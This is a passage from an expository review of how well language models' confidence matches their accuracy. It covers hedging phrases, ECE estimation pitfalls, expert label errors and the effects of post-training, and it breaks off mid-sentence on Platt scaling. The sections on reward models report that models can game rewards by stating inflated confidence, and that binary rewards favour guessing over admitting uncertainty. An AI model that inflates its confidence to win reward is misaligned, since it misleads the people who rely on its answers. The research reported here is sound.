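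Some of the disagreement comes from the way researchers read token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers, the stated confidences and the right-or-wrong marks fixed, and changed only the text placed before each answer when reading its probability. When the answer followed only the bare question, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, they reached 0.757. These averages cover five fairly small open models on four datasets, but the effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. A claim that one source is better than another therefore means little without the exact prompts.

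### Turning "probably" into a number

The simplest way to score a hedge is to assign each phrase a fixed probability. Tian and colleagues had models choose from phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and took each phrase's probability from a survey of 123 people. They also tried replacing the survey numbers with the model's accuracy when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions. For GPT-3.5 on the science questions, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.166 to 0.064.

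Using the survey as the dictionary tests whether the model's words would give readers the right impression, while using measured accuracy tests only whether the model uses those words consistently. A model could pass the second test even if it wrote "unlikely" beside its best answers.

Dictionaries that convert phrases to probabilities also miss some of the phrases people use. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its numbers from a meta-analysis of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found an 18-phrase survey too narrow for natural conversation and trained a model to score hedged sentences instead. Asking an ordinary language model to do the conversion is risky. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank such phrases in much the same order as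 people do but assign them higher probabilities.

A single number also hides disagreement between readers. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, represent each phrase by a probability distribution, which they can fit to survey answers. "Maybe", for instance, could be Beta(2, 2), a hump centred on 0.5 with density 6x(1 − x). The ECE calculation then divides each answer among the bins. With five equal bins, an answer marked "maybe" counts as 0.104 of an answer in the lowest bin, then 0.248, 0.296, 0.248 and 0.104. If wᵢₘ is the share of answer i that falls in bin m, and yᵢ is 1 or 0 as in the Brier score, the accuracy in the bin is

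accₘ = Σ wᵢₘ yᵢ / Σ wᵢₘ

The bin's weight becomes Σ wᵢₘ / N, and its confidence is the weighted average of the confidence values inside it. The rest of the formula stays the same.

Vague words therefore increase ECE. The random guesser from the earlier sections, whose confidence is always 50%, has an ECE of zero. If it always answers "maybe", its ECE with this distribution and narrow bins is about 0.19, because some readers take "maybe" to mean 0.3 and others 0.7, and neither matches its 50% accuracy.

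Wang and colleagues applied the same method to radiologists, using 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports and treating the more detailed CT report as the truth. Radiologists were generally overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". The method can also be used to recommend different words, such as "may" instead of "likely" for edema, a build-up of fluid.

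Language models were better calibrated when they expressed confidence in phrases than when they stated probabilities. On science questions, with each phrase converted to its average probability, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 with phrases and 0.24 with stated probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.07 and 0.18 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had supplied both the phrases and their probabilities, and its probabilities worked better than those taken from a survey of people. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to hedges than people do, so a human reader may infer less confidence from a phrase than the value used to calculate the ECE.

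Sentences often combine hedges, as in "I believe this is probably viral". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the whole statement. Several language models estimate how confident it sounds, and a distribution Beta(α, β) summarises their estimates. Its mean, α / (α + β), is the typical estimate, and α + β is larger when the estimates agree more closely. The system then corrects the mean using answers already marked right or wrong, finds hedges whose distribution is similar to the corrected one, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. Because the estimates came from language models, a developer would need to check the results with human readers.

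### Confidence in a page of advice

A page of legal or medical advice might contain 20 claims. If each has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole page is free of errors is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Both numbers are perfectly calibrated, but "correct" means that a single claim is right for the first and that all 20 are right for the second. The score for the whole page doesn't show where any errors are, so a lawyer who sees only 0.36 has to check everything.

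*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to score each claim in an answer separately. A language model splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words, and a verifier checks each one, sometimes using retrieved documents or a web search. The system converts the results into calibrated scores, so accepting a claim scored 0.85 carries about a 15% risk of error. It can then combine the scores using their average or minimum. With 19 claims at 0.99 and one at 0.30, the average is 0.96 and the minimum is 0.30. If the low-scoring claim is a drug dose, relying on the average could be dangerous.

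Agreement can also be measured claim by claim. *DECK* (2026) proposes counting how many other runs contain or imply the same claim, but matching claims that another run rewords or reorders remains an open problem.

Scoring smaller pieces of an answer doesn't guarantee more informative confidence scores. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) used long tasks with exactly one right answer, such as multiplying matrices, so that a program could mark every piece without a judge. Across more than 50 models, confidence separated right from wrong better for lines than for single items. Within one answer, the AUROC for single items was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, which is little better than chance. Token probabilities were better than stated confidence on both calibration and ranking. Errors also clustered. When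 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. The figure of 0.36 is therefore based on an unrealistic assumption that errors are independent. Advice is even harder to score, because splitting it into claims and checking them introduces further mistakes.

Claim scores also miss omissions. If advice leaves out a filing deadline or a dangerous drug interaction, there is no claim to give a low score.

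A rubric that requires the deadline can catch this. To calculate ECE, a developer sets a pass mark and counts every answer that reaches it as correct, but the result depends on the mark. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8, and 80 of them earn at least 70% of the rubric's points, but only 50 earn at least 85%. The ECE is zero with a pass mark of 70% and 0.30 with a pass mark of 85%. With a pass mark, a barely adequate answer also counts the same as an excellent one, and points for a clear explanation can make up for a wrong dose unless the rubric requires the correct dose.

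*RubricRefine* (2026) uses a rubric to produce the confidence score itself. An automated grader scores a model's attempt at a task that uses software tools, and the confidence is that score divided by the maximum. The researchers could test this measure because the tasks had known answers. Without such a test, earning 60% of the points can't be read as a 60% chance of being right.

### Experts who read and systems that sort

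Hedging words attached to particular claims work best for an expert who sees only the text, provided that experts in the field read those words as the developer intends. The model's habitual hedges aren't reliable enough for this, so a developer can estimate confidence from agreement among the model's answers, correct the estimate using graded answers from the field, and then choose the wording, as the system of Yeh and colleagues allows.

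In medicine, the expert also needs to know what evidence is missing. Ren and colleagues' own method, MedConf, retrieves medical texts about the proposed diagnosis and lists the symptoms to expect. It compares the list with what the patient has reported and marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted before giving a score. A doctor can check that list, which wouldn't be possible if the model gave only a figure such as 30%.

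Agreement between repeated runs is the best starting point for an automatic system that sorts answers by confidence and sends the doubtful ones to a person, if the answers are easy to compare. It takes perhaps 10 or 16 runs per question. Token probabilities need almost no extra computation where the provider releases them, but the developer has to keep the prompt fixed and test them on questions from the field. Training may provide the information in repeated runs with less computation. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to state the uncertainty that repeated sampling had revealed. On new trivia and search questions, its ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.07 and its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82, with no repeated sampling after training.

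## How far can a reported calibration error be trusted?

A reported expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07 may mean that the model is overconfident, or that it is perfectly calibrated but was tested on too few questions. ECE is an estimate that depends on how many answers the test contains, how the developer groups them and whether the experts marked them correctly.

### Why small tests inflate the error

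A perfectly calibrated model can still have a nonzero ECE. Suppose such a model answers 200 test questions, and the answers are sorted by confidence into ten groups of 20. If the true accuracy is close to 0.8 in every group, each group should contain about 16 correct answers, but by chance some will contain 14 and others 18. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so groups above and below 16 both add to the total instead of offsetting each other.

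If each of n answers has a probability p of being correct, the accuracy of the group varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) / n). The average distance from p, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 times that (the exact factor for a bell curve is √(2/π)). A perfectly calibrated model will therefore show

ECE ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 20 answers in each group, the average error due to chance is 0.8 × √(0.16 / 20) = 0.07. With 200 in each group, it is 0.8 × √(0.16 / 200) = 0.02. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1,000 answers per group, or 10,000 across all ten groups.

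Few specialist tests are large, because expert-marked questions are expensive. At the pace of ProfBench's specialists, 2,000 tasks would take 20,000 to 40,000 hours. Exam questions with an answer key cost far less, so calibration is easier to measure on exams than on professional work.

The inflation is largest for the best-calibrated models. If confidence were 0.10 too high in every group of 20 answers, the measured ECE would be about 0.11, close to the true value. If a developer then removed the whole error, the measured ECE would fall only to 0.07, although the true value would be zero.

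*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows how sample size affects the measured ECE of language models, using random subsets of a 771-question test of gender bias. The average ECE was 0.263 with 50 questions and 0.240 with 500. The smaller samples inflated the average only modestly because the real error was large. But the standard deviation between subsets of 50 was 0.038, so a single 50-question test could easily have given 0.22 or 0.30.

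In simulations by Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), reported in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably.

### Equal widths or equal numbers

Most studies group answers by equal ranges of confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. Others sort the answers by confidence and put the same number in each group. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two methods by fitting curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and generating artificial test results from the curves, so they knew the true calibration error. Groups with equal numbers of answers consistently gave the less biased estimate.

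Image classifiers, like language models, mostly give high confidences, so if the groups cover equal ranges of confidence, the lower ones are almost empty. Roelofs and colleagues squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. Each occupied group, even one with only two answers, then adds about p(1 − p) / N of noise, where p is the group's true accuracy and N is the number of answers in the whole test.

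For example, suppose 180 of 200 answers have confidence above 0.9 and are 95% accurate, while the other 20 are spread across nine lower-confidence groups and are about 50% accurate. For a perfectly calibrated model, ten groups of equal width give a squared error of (0.0475 + 9 × 0.25) / 200 = 0.0115, with a square root of 0.11. Ten groups of equal size give (9 × 0.0475 + 0.25) / 200 = 0.0034, with a square root of 0.06. With ordinary ECE, which doesn't square the gaps, both methods give about 0.04, so the advantage of equal-size groups may be smaller for the figures that most papers publish.

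Equal-size groups are also awkward when a model states "95%" for hundreds of answers, because a boundary then has to separate answers with identical confidence. If the model uses only a few confidence values, making each value its own group is simpler.

Large groups can hide real errors. Suppose a group contains 50 answers at confidence 0.81, of which 45 are correct, and 50 at 0.89, of which 40 are correct. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the group adds nothing to ECE, yet the model is underconfident by 0.09 on half the answers and overconfident by 0.09 on the rest. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) includes a short program that uses this effect to get an ECE of 0.003 from a badly miscalibrated model. Using many small groups instead creates false errors, so a developer has to trade one problem against the other.

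### Better estimators and their limits

Debiasing estimates the noise in each group and subtracts it. For squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, the estimate is accₘ(1 − accₘ) / (nₘ − 1), where accₘ is the group's accuracy and nₘ is its number of answers. If 14 of 20 answers at confidence 0.80 are correct, the squared gap is 0.010 and the estimated noise is 0.7 × 0.3 / 19 = 0.011. The noise estimate is larger than the squared gap, so this group provides no evidence of miscalibration.

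Roelofs and colleagues' own method, ECE-sweep, increases the number of equal-size groups as long as accuracy rises with confidence from one group to the next. Debiasing was more accurate than the sweep for perfectly calibrated models but less accurate for miscalibrated ones. When they used each estimator to pick a recalibration method for the ten classifiers, the sweep agreed with their best estimate of the right choice seven times and standard ECE three times.

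*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies the sweep to language models. But the sweep assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, and Müller and colleagues found no such relation for the percentages that ordinary chat models state. Without that relation, the sweep may stop at one or two large groups, where errors can cancel.

ECE can also jump after a trivial change in confidence. If a model is right on half its answers and always reports a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is zero. If it instead reports 0.501 for the correct answers and 0.499 for the wrong ones, its ECE is 0.499. Grouping the answers into ten confidence ranges of equal width gives this value, because a boundary at 0.5 separates the correct answers from the wrong ones, but using eleven ranges puts all the answers in the middle one and gives an estimate of zero.

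*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of this example and proposes measuring how far a model's confidences would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. Here the distance is only 0.001, because moving every confidence to 0.5 is enough. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that the confidences and marks alone determine this distance only to within a quadratic uncertainty, so a distance of 0.1 may be impossible to tell from one nearer 0.01.

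Smooth calibration error approximates the distance without using groups. It gives each answer a weight h between −1 and 1, which depends on its confidence and can't change faster than the confidence does. The error is the largest possible average of

h(confidence) × (outcome − confidence)

In the example, the weights for 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, so the smooth error is about 0.0005. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, note that the smooth error's sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For those who still want to use groups, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the boundaries by a random amount and adding the average group width to the resulting error to get an upper bound on the distance.

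These jumps may rarely matter in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) removed the jumps by adding small random changes to image classifiers' scores before calculating the error, and got almost the same results as with standard ECE. But language models that repeat a few round percentages may be more affected, because in a finite set of questions a jump can occur only where several questions share the same confidence.

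Without assumptions about the data, any estimator of squared calibration error can be off by at least c(1 − c) / 2 on average, where c is a confidence inside the range the model uses. For c = 0.5 this bound is 0.125, and more data doesn't reduce it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states this result, adapted from earlier work by Angelopoulos and others.

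Every reported ECE depends on some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence. Suppose a model's confidences all lie very close to 0.5 and never repeat exactly. If every answer has an even chance of being right, the squared calibration error is about zero. If answers at 0.5013 are always right and answers at 0.5014 always wrong, with the same erratic pattern across the other values, it is about 0.25. A test contains each value only once and produces the same mixture of right and wrong answers in both cases, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them. The erratic case is far-fetched, and it is reasonable to assume that accuracy changes gradually with confidence.

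Chatterjee and Barber's alternative, rankECE, sorts the answers by confidence and subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome. It then multiplies each difference by the next one and averages the products. If neighbouring answers are overconfident, their differences are negative on average, so the product is positive on average. With perfect calibration, the products average out to zero. For 500 answers with confidence near 0.8, rankECE would have to exceed 1.645 × 0.16 / √500 = 0.012 for their large-sample test to detect miscalibration at the usual 5% level. A value of 0.012 corresponds to a steady gap of about 0.11 between confidence and accuracy. That gap is close to the limit that Roelofs and colleagues found for tests of that size, so detecting smaller gaps would still take more questions.

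In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a correction to some of the answers and measure how much it helps on the others. An imperfect correction removes only part of the error, so this estimate is too low on average, whereas noise pushes standard ECE up. Reporting both gives a rough range for the true error, if errors don't cancel out within the groups used to compute ECE.

### A good average and a badly calibrated specialty

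Calibration errors can cancel between specialties even when every answer has the same confidence. Suppose a model gives 1,000 medical answers at confidence 0.80. It gets 747 of 900 right in common specialties, or 83%, and 53 of 100 in a rare one. Overall it is right 800 times, so its ECE is zero, but in the rare specialty it is overconfident by 0.27. The developer would have to calculate ECE separately for each specialty to see this, because finer confidence bins would still group all the answers together.

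In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open language models on questions from eleven clinical specialties and found that calibration varied between them. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model at about 89%, but Llama-3.1-70B, with about 85% accuracy, was better calibrated. Each of the six common specialties had only 145 questions, and they divided these into ten groups to calculate ECE. If each group held the same number of questions, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy would still show an ECE of about 0.08 in each of these specialties, so some of the variation could be noise.

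*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) had the same difficulty with a rule meant to keep errors below 15% among the medical exam answers it accepts. The guarantee applies to the questions as a whole, not to each specialty. The rule accepted an unusually small share of answers in endocrinology and neurology, although error rates in those specialties were among the lowest. The analysis included 42 cardiology questions and only 29 hematology questions. The rule accepted about 20 of the hematology answers, so one more mistake among them would raise the error rate by about five percentage points.

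*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) studied classifiers (not language models) that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients. Most had an overall ECE between 1% and 3%, which the paper calls "deceptively low" because calibration was poor for individual conditions. Part of that contrast arises because the paper calculates calibration separately for patients who turned out to have a condition and those who didn't. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk and 20 of them have the condition, it will look underconfident by 80 percentage points on those 20. A fairer check would calculate calibration for one condition across all the patients who received a prediction for it, whether or not they had it.

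### When the expert's mark is wrong

ECE treats every mark as the truth. Suppose a model reports 0.9 for all its answers and is right on 90% of them, but 10% of the marks are flipped at random. An answer now counts as correct if it is right and the mark is sound, or if it is wrong and the mark is flipped:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The model appears overconfident by 0.08, although it is perfectly calibrated. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests with several options, where a wrong answer counts as correct only if it matches an incorrect answer key. With four options, the apparent accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3 = 0.813.

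Having several experts mark each answer can reduce the effect of marking errors. If three experts each make independent errors 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the apparent accuracy rises from 0.82 to 0.878. Adding more questions doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.82. Voting also won't correct mistakes that experts share because they follow the same outdated guideline.

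If the developer knows the error rates, the correction is simple. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, write a for the share of wrong answers that an expert marks as right, and b for the share of right answers that the expert marks as right. Then

true accuracy = (apparent accuracy − a) / (b − a)

In the example, this is (0.82 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.9. The division also magnifies sampling noise, by a quarter here and by more when experts are less reliable. Developers rarely know a and b, but they can estimate them from agreement among three or more experts. This works only if the experts make independent errors and are no more error-prone on questions where the model's confidence is low, and both conditions probably fail in hard cases.

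Wrong marks do more harm when developers use them to adjust a model's confidence. In the example, recalibration would lower the confidence from 0.9 to 0.82 and make a perfectly calibrated model underconfident. Hanada and Futami simulated unreliable annotators on four tabular datasets. On an income-prediction task, a standard correction fitted to the unreliable labels raised the ECE from 0.066 to 0.122, while one that allowed for the label errors lowered it to 0.030. With real human labels for images, ordinary recalibration cut the apparent ECE from 0.028 to 0.005 but increased the error measured against the reference labels.

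Reference answers can have error rates well above 10%. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), one emergency physician audited 241 reference answers to questions about hospital records and found only 44% fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. Many errors came from the software that prepared the answers, which, for example, confused drugs ordered in hospital with drugs prescribed at discharge. None of the reference answers about changes in treatment was fully correct. Errors like these are systematic, so a single correction for the whole test would not remove them.

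*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes similar problems in a test of medical calculations, including questions that nobody could answer from the patient's record. A physician reviewed seven automated error reports and agreed with all of them. The physician chose these from cases already marked as suspicious, so the result doesn't show how common errors are in the whole test.

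### What a usable report states

Most developers don't publish a calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports for nine models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They present their review as an illustration rather than a full survey and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. GPT-4's technical report did include calibration results, so the lack of a method doesn't explain the omission. The researchers want leaderboards to add a column for calibration and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw.

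A column with only an ECE in it would be hard to interpret. A usable report also states:

- **The source of the confidence**, with the exact prompt, and what counted as a correct answer.
- **The grouping**, meaning the number of groups and whether they have equal widths or equal numbers of answers.
- **The sample size**, overall, in each group and in each specialty, along with who marked the answers and how often a second expert found a mark to be wrong.
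- **An interval.** *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) gets one by drawing a new sample of the same size from the test answers many times, with repeats allowed, and taking the middle 95% of the results. This shows how much the estimate varies but doesn't remove the inflation.
- **The Brier score**, which needs no groups, and the direction of the error. *ConfidenceBench* gives the average of confidence minus outcome, which is positive when a model is overconfident overall.

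It would also help to state what ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test. A developer can find this by keeping the model's confidences, randomly marking each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, calculating ECE, and repeating the marking and calculation a few thousand times. If the reported 0.07 falls within the usual range of those results, the test has not shown that the model is miscalibrated.

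## Does training on human or expert feedback make models overconfident?

Post-training usually raises a language model's confidence by more than its accuracy, but the effect depends on the training data and the reward function. The evidence is much better for ordinary post-training than for training on experts' feedback.

### The first before-and-after comparisons

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) included two reliability diagrams for multiple-choice questions, from before and after post-training. The points lay close to the diagonal before post-training and farther from it afterward. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even when it makes a model more accurate.

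Pre-training encourages base models to be calibrated. The penalty for each token in the training text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Like the Brier score, this is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match how often each token comes next. A reward for answers that people like is not a proper scoring rule, so maximizing it need not produce calibrated probabilities.

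In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found poor calibration in Anthropic models after reinforcement learning on people's preferences, and largely repaired it by changing one number. A language model gives each option a raw score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(option) = exp(z / T) / Σ exp(z / T)

The sum runs over all the options, and T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 0.95 into 0.76 and 0.60 into 0.54. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The same temperature of 2.5 worked on three different tests, which suggests that training had mostly exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature cannot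 fix.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed a small model, LLaMA-7B, through each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on example answers generally raised its expected calibration error (ECE), and repeated passes over the same examples usually raised it further. Reinforcement learning on preferences then made little difference.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4 ranked the answers, so the preferences were not human. At this stage the researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. They had already found that LoRA limited the harm from training on example answers, so it may have protected the model during reinforcement learning too.

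Training on answers written by another language model harmed calibration more than training on answers written by volunteers, perhaps because the volunteers' answers were more varied. After one pass over the volunteers' answers, the model was better calibrated on multiple-choice questions than the base model, but later passes reversed this.

### Six models before and after

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It measured each model's confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the option letters. The "after" columns show results for the post-trained models in their usual chat format.

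| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated after post-training. On average, accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points and ECE by 0.158. Calibration worsened more for the smaller model in each family. Gemma 3 4B ended with an ECE about equal to its error rate, as it would if it were certain of every answer.

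Most of the increase in ECE, 0.131, appeared when the researchers gave the post-trained models the same plain prompt as the base models. The chat format, which marks who is speaking, added the remaining 0.027. The comparison covers each company's whole post-training process, so it can't show whether training on example answers, training on preferences or some other stage raised ECE.

The chat format matters partly because models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. The researchers showed the post-trained models an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. Depending on how they asked, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn than when it appeared in the user's.

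Moving the answer to the user's turn therefore reduces overconfidence without any training, and in these tests it lowered average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26. But the researchers asked about all four options for each question, so only a quarter of the answers were correct, and any change that lowered confidence in every answer would have reduced ECE. The benefit may be smaller when a model rates only its preferred answer.

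Post-training can also improve calibration. In Cataneo's *Resisting Correction* (2026), the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.2 3B had an ECE of 0.28 on school mathematics problems, compared with 0.65 for the base version. The result comes from one small model and 500 problems, and the base version's high ECE left plenty of room for improvement. An overconfident model's ECE can also fall simply because its accuracy rises faster than its confidence.

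### Reward models that prefer confident answers

One way preference training can cause overconfidence is through the reward model, which scores answers in place of human judges during reinforcement learning. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They gave reward models two copies of each answer, one stating a random confidence of 7 or more out of 10 and the other 3 or less. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was the better or worse of its pair.

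The reward models chose the worse answer much more often when it was given with high confidence and the better answer with low confidence. A language model trained on such a reward can raise its score by expressing more confidence, without improving its answers. The bias may come partly from human raters preferring assertive answers, but this experiment tested only the reward models.

As expected, two language models gave a fairly wide range of confidence scores on a set of common-sense questions before preference training and mostly high scores afterwards. One was trained with reinforcement learning and a reward model and the other with direct preference optimization, so skipping the separate reward model did not prevent the rise in confidence.

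Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trains the reward model on extra comparisons to reward high confidence in good answers and low confidence in bad ones. On school mathematics problems, this lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The second remedy changes the reward itself:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (confidence − 0.5)

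Here r is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence statement, and the average comes from recent answers. If the average is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 with a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.1 with a confidence of 0.1. For an answer that scores 0.5, a confidence of 0.9 lowers the reward to 0.1.

Neither remedy needs an answer key, which makes both attractive for professional work. But the adjusted reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It changes linearly with stated confidence, so when the expected score is above average, claiming complete certainty earns the most reward, even if the answer has only a 70% chance of being right. The formula also depends on the accuracy of the reward model, which could still give a high score to a plausible legal argument based on a repealed statute.

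### A reward that ignores confidence

When an answer can be checked automatically, developers often use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward then equals the chance of being right, whatever confidence the model states.

The reward also favours guessing over saying "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while not answering earns nothing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks have the same flaw.

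Rewarding correct answers can raise token probabilities more directly. If a model answers a training question correctly in 70% of its attempts, it can increase its reward by putting all its probability on the correct answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, unless the objective includes a term to preserve variety, the best possible policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. This certainty can carry over to new questions where the favoured answer is wrong.

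In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. With the right-or-wrong reward, the model reached 63% accuracy on new questions of the same kind. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same results a model with that accuracy would get if it always claimed 100% confidence.

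Its ECE still improved from 0.53, because its accuracy rose from about 40%. The harm is clearer on six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Ma and colleagues' results show the same complication. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, and its average confidence on AIME24, a hard competition, rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. But its accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy did not widen. Across five mathematics tests, the model became better calibrated by ECE, which fell from 0.435 to 0.372 for its stated confidence, but that confidence became less useful for finding mistakes, with AUROC falling from 0.61 to 0.53.

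Further training can also correct poor calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares imitation, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization, using the same data and starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Imitation restored good calibration. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only because it raised accuracy.

The two studies used different kinds of imitation, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the harm that Zhu and colleagues found from example answers. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the model learned from its own correct solutions, and its training data also included exercises in judging answers. Zhu and colleagues trained their model to imitate other writers' answers, without such exercises.

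### Medical models and other specialised models

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the general model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. UltraMedical chose the right definition of a medical term 74.1% of the time, against 76.1% for the general model, a difference small enough to be chance. It was clearly worse at deciding whether a word was medical jargon (53.1% against 58.8%). It was also more overconfident on both tasks, especially when its confidence was high.

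UltraMedical tended to mistake ordinary words in medical records, such as "tablet", for jargon. It made this mistake in 367 of the 368 cases where it was wrong and the general model was right. Keng and Sun could not train a good enough medical model of their own for a controlled comparison, so some other feature of UltraMedical's training may explain the difference.

Evidence from medical models that interpret images is mixed. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked four models 1,179 questions about medical images. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, had an average ECE of 44%, compared with 28% for the general model Molmo. Du and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration, but the two models differ in many other ways. MedVLM-R1, a second medical model, trained with reinforcement learning, had the lowest ECE of the four, at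 26%. No model's stated confidence was much use for ranking its answers, as the highest average AUROC was 0.56.

A broader test suggests that the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers six models, three tasks (translation, reading questions and mathematics) and twelve ways of calculating confidence, which gives 216 combinations. After fine-tuning on example answers, confidence became a worse guide to quality in 112 combinations and a better one in 104. The worsening was statistically significant in 43 combinations and the improvement in 47.

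The measure in that study is closer to AUROC than to ECE. It tracks how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the least confident ones are removed. The results therefore show that fine-tuning can make a model's confidence better or worse at ranking its answers by quality, but not how often it makes a model overconfident. None of the three tasks was medical, legal or otherwise specialised.

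None of these studies separates the effect of expert feedback from that of ordinary feedback. The medical models learned from medical data rather than doctors' judgements, and the preference studies did not compare specialists with lay raters. Specialists can spot confident errors that other people miss, so their choices might reward assertive wording less, but this is a guess.

A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same pairs of answers, one using specialists' choices and the other using ordinary users' choices, and then compare their calibration on the same questions. The 7,034 medical pairs described in the first section would suit this experiment because both users and physicians have judged them.

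### Correcting confidence after training

The easiest remedies adjust a model's confidence after training, without changing the model itself. According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling is widely used and often works better than training methods such as label smoothing, which trains a model to aim for slightly less than full certainty. To apply temperature scaling, the developer collects answers marked right or wrong and chooses the temperature that makes the model's probabilities best fit those marks. This requires access to the model's token scores or probabilities.

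Platt scaling works with any confidence number, including a stated percentage. It passes the original confidence c through an S-shaped curve:

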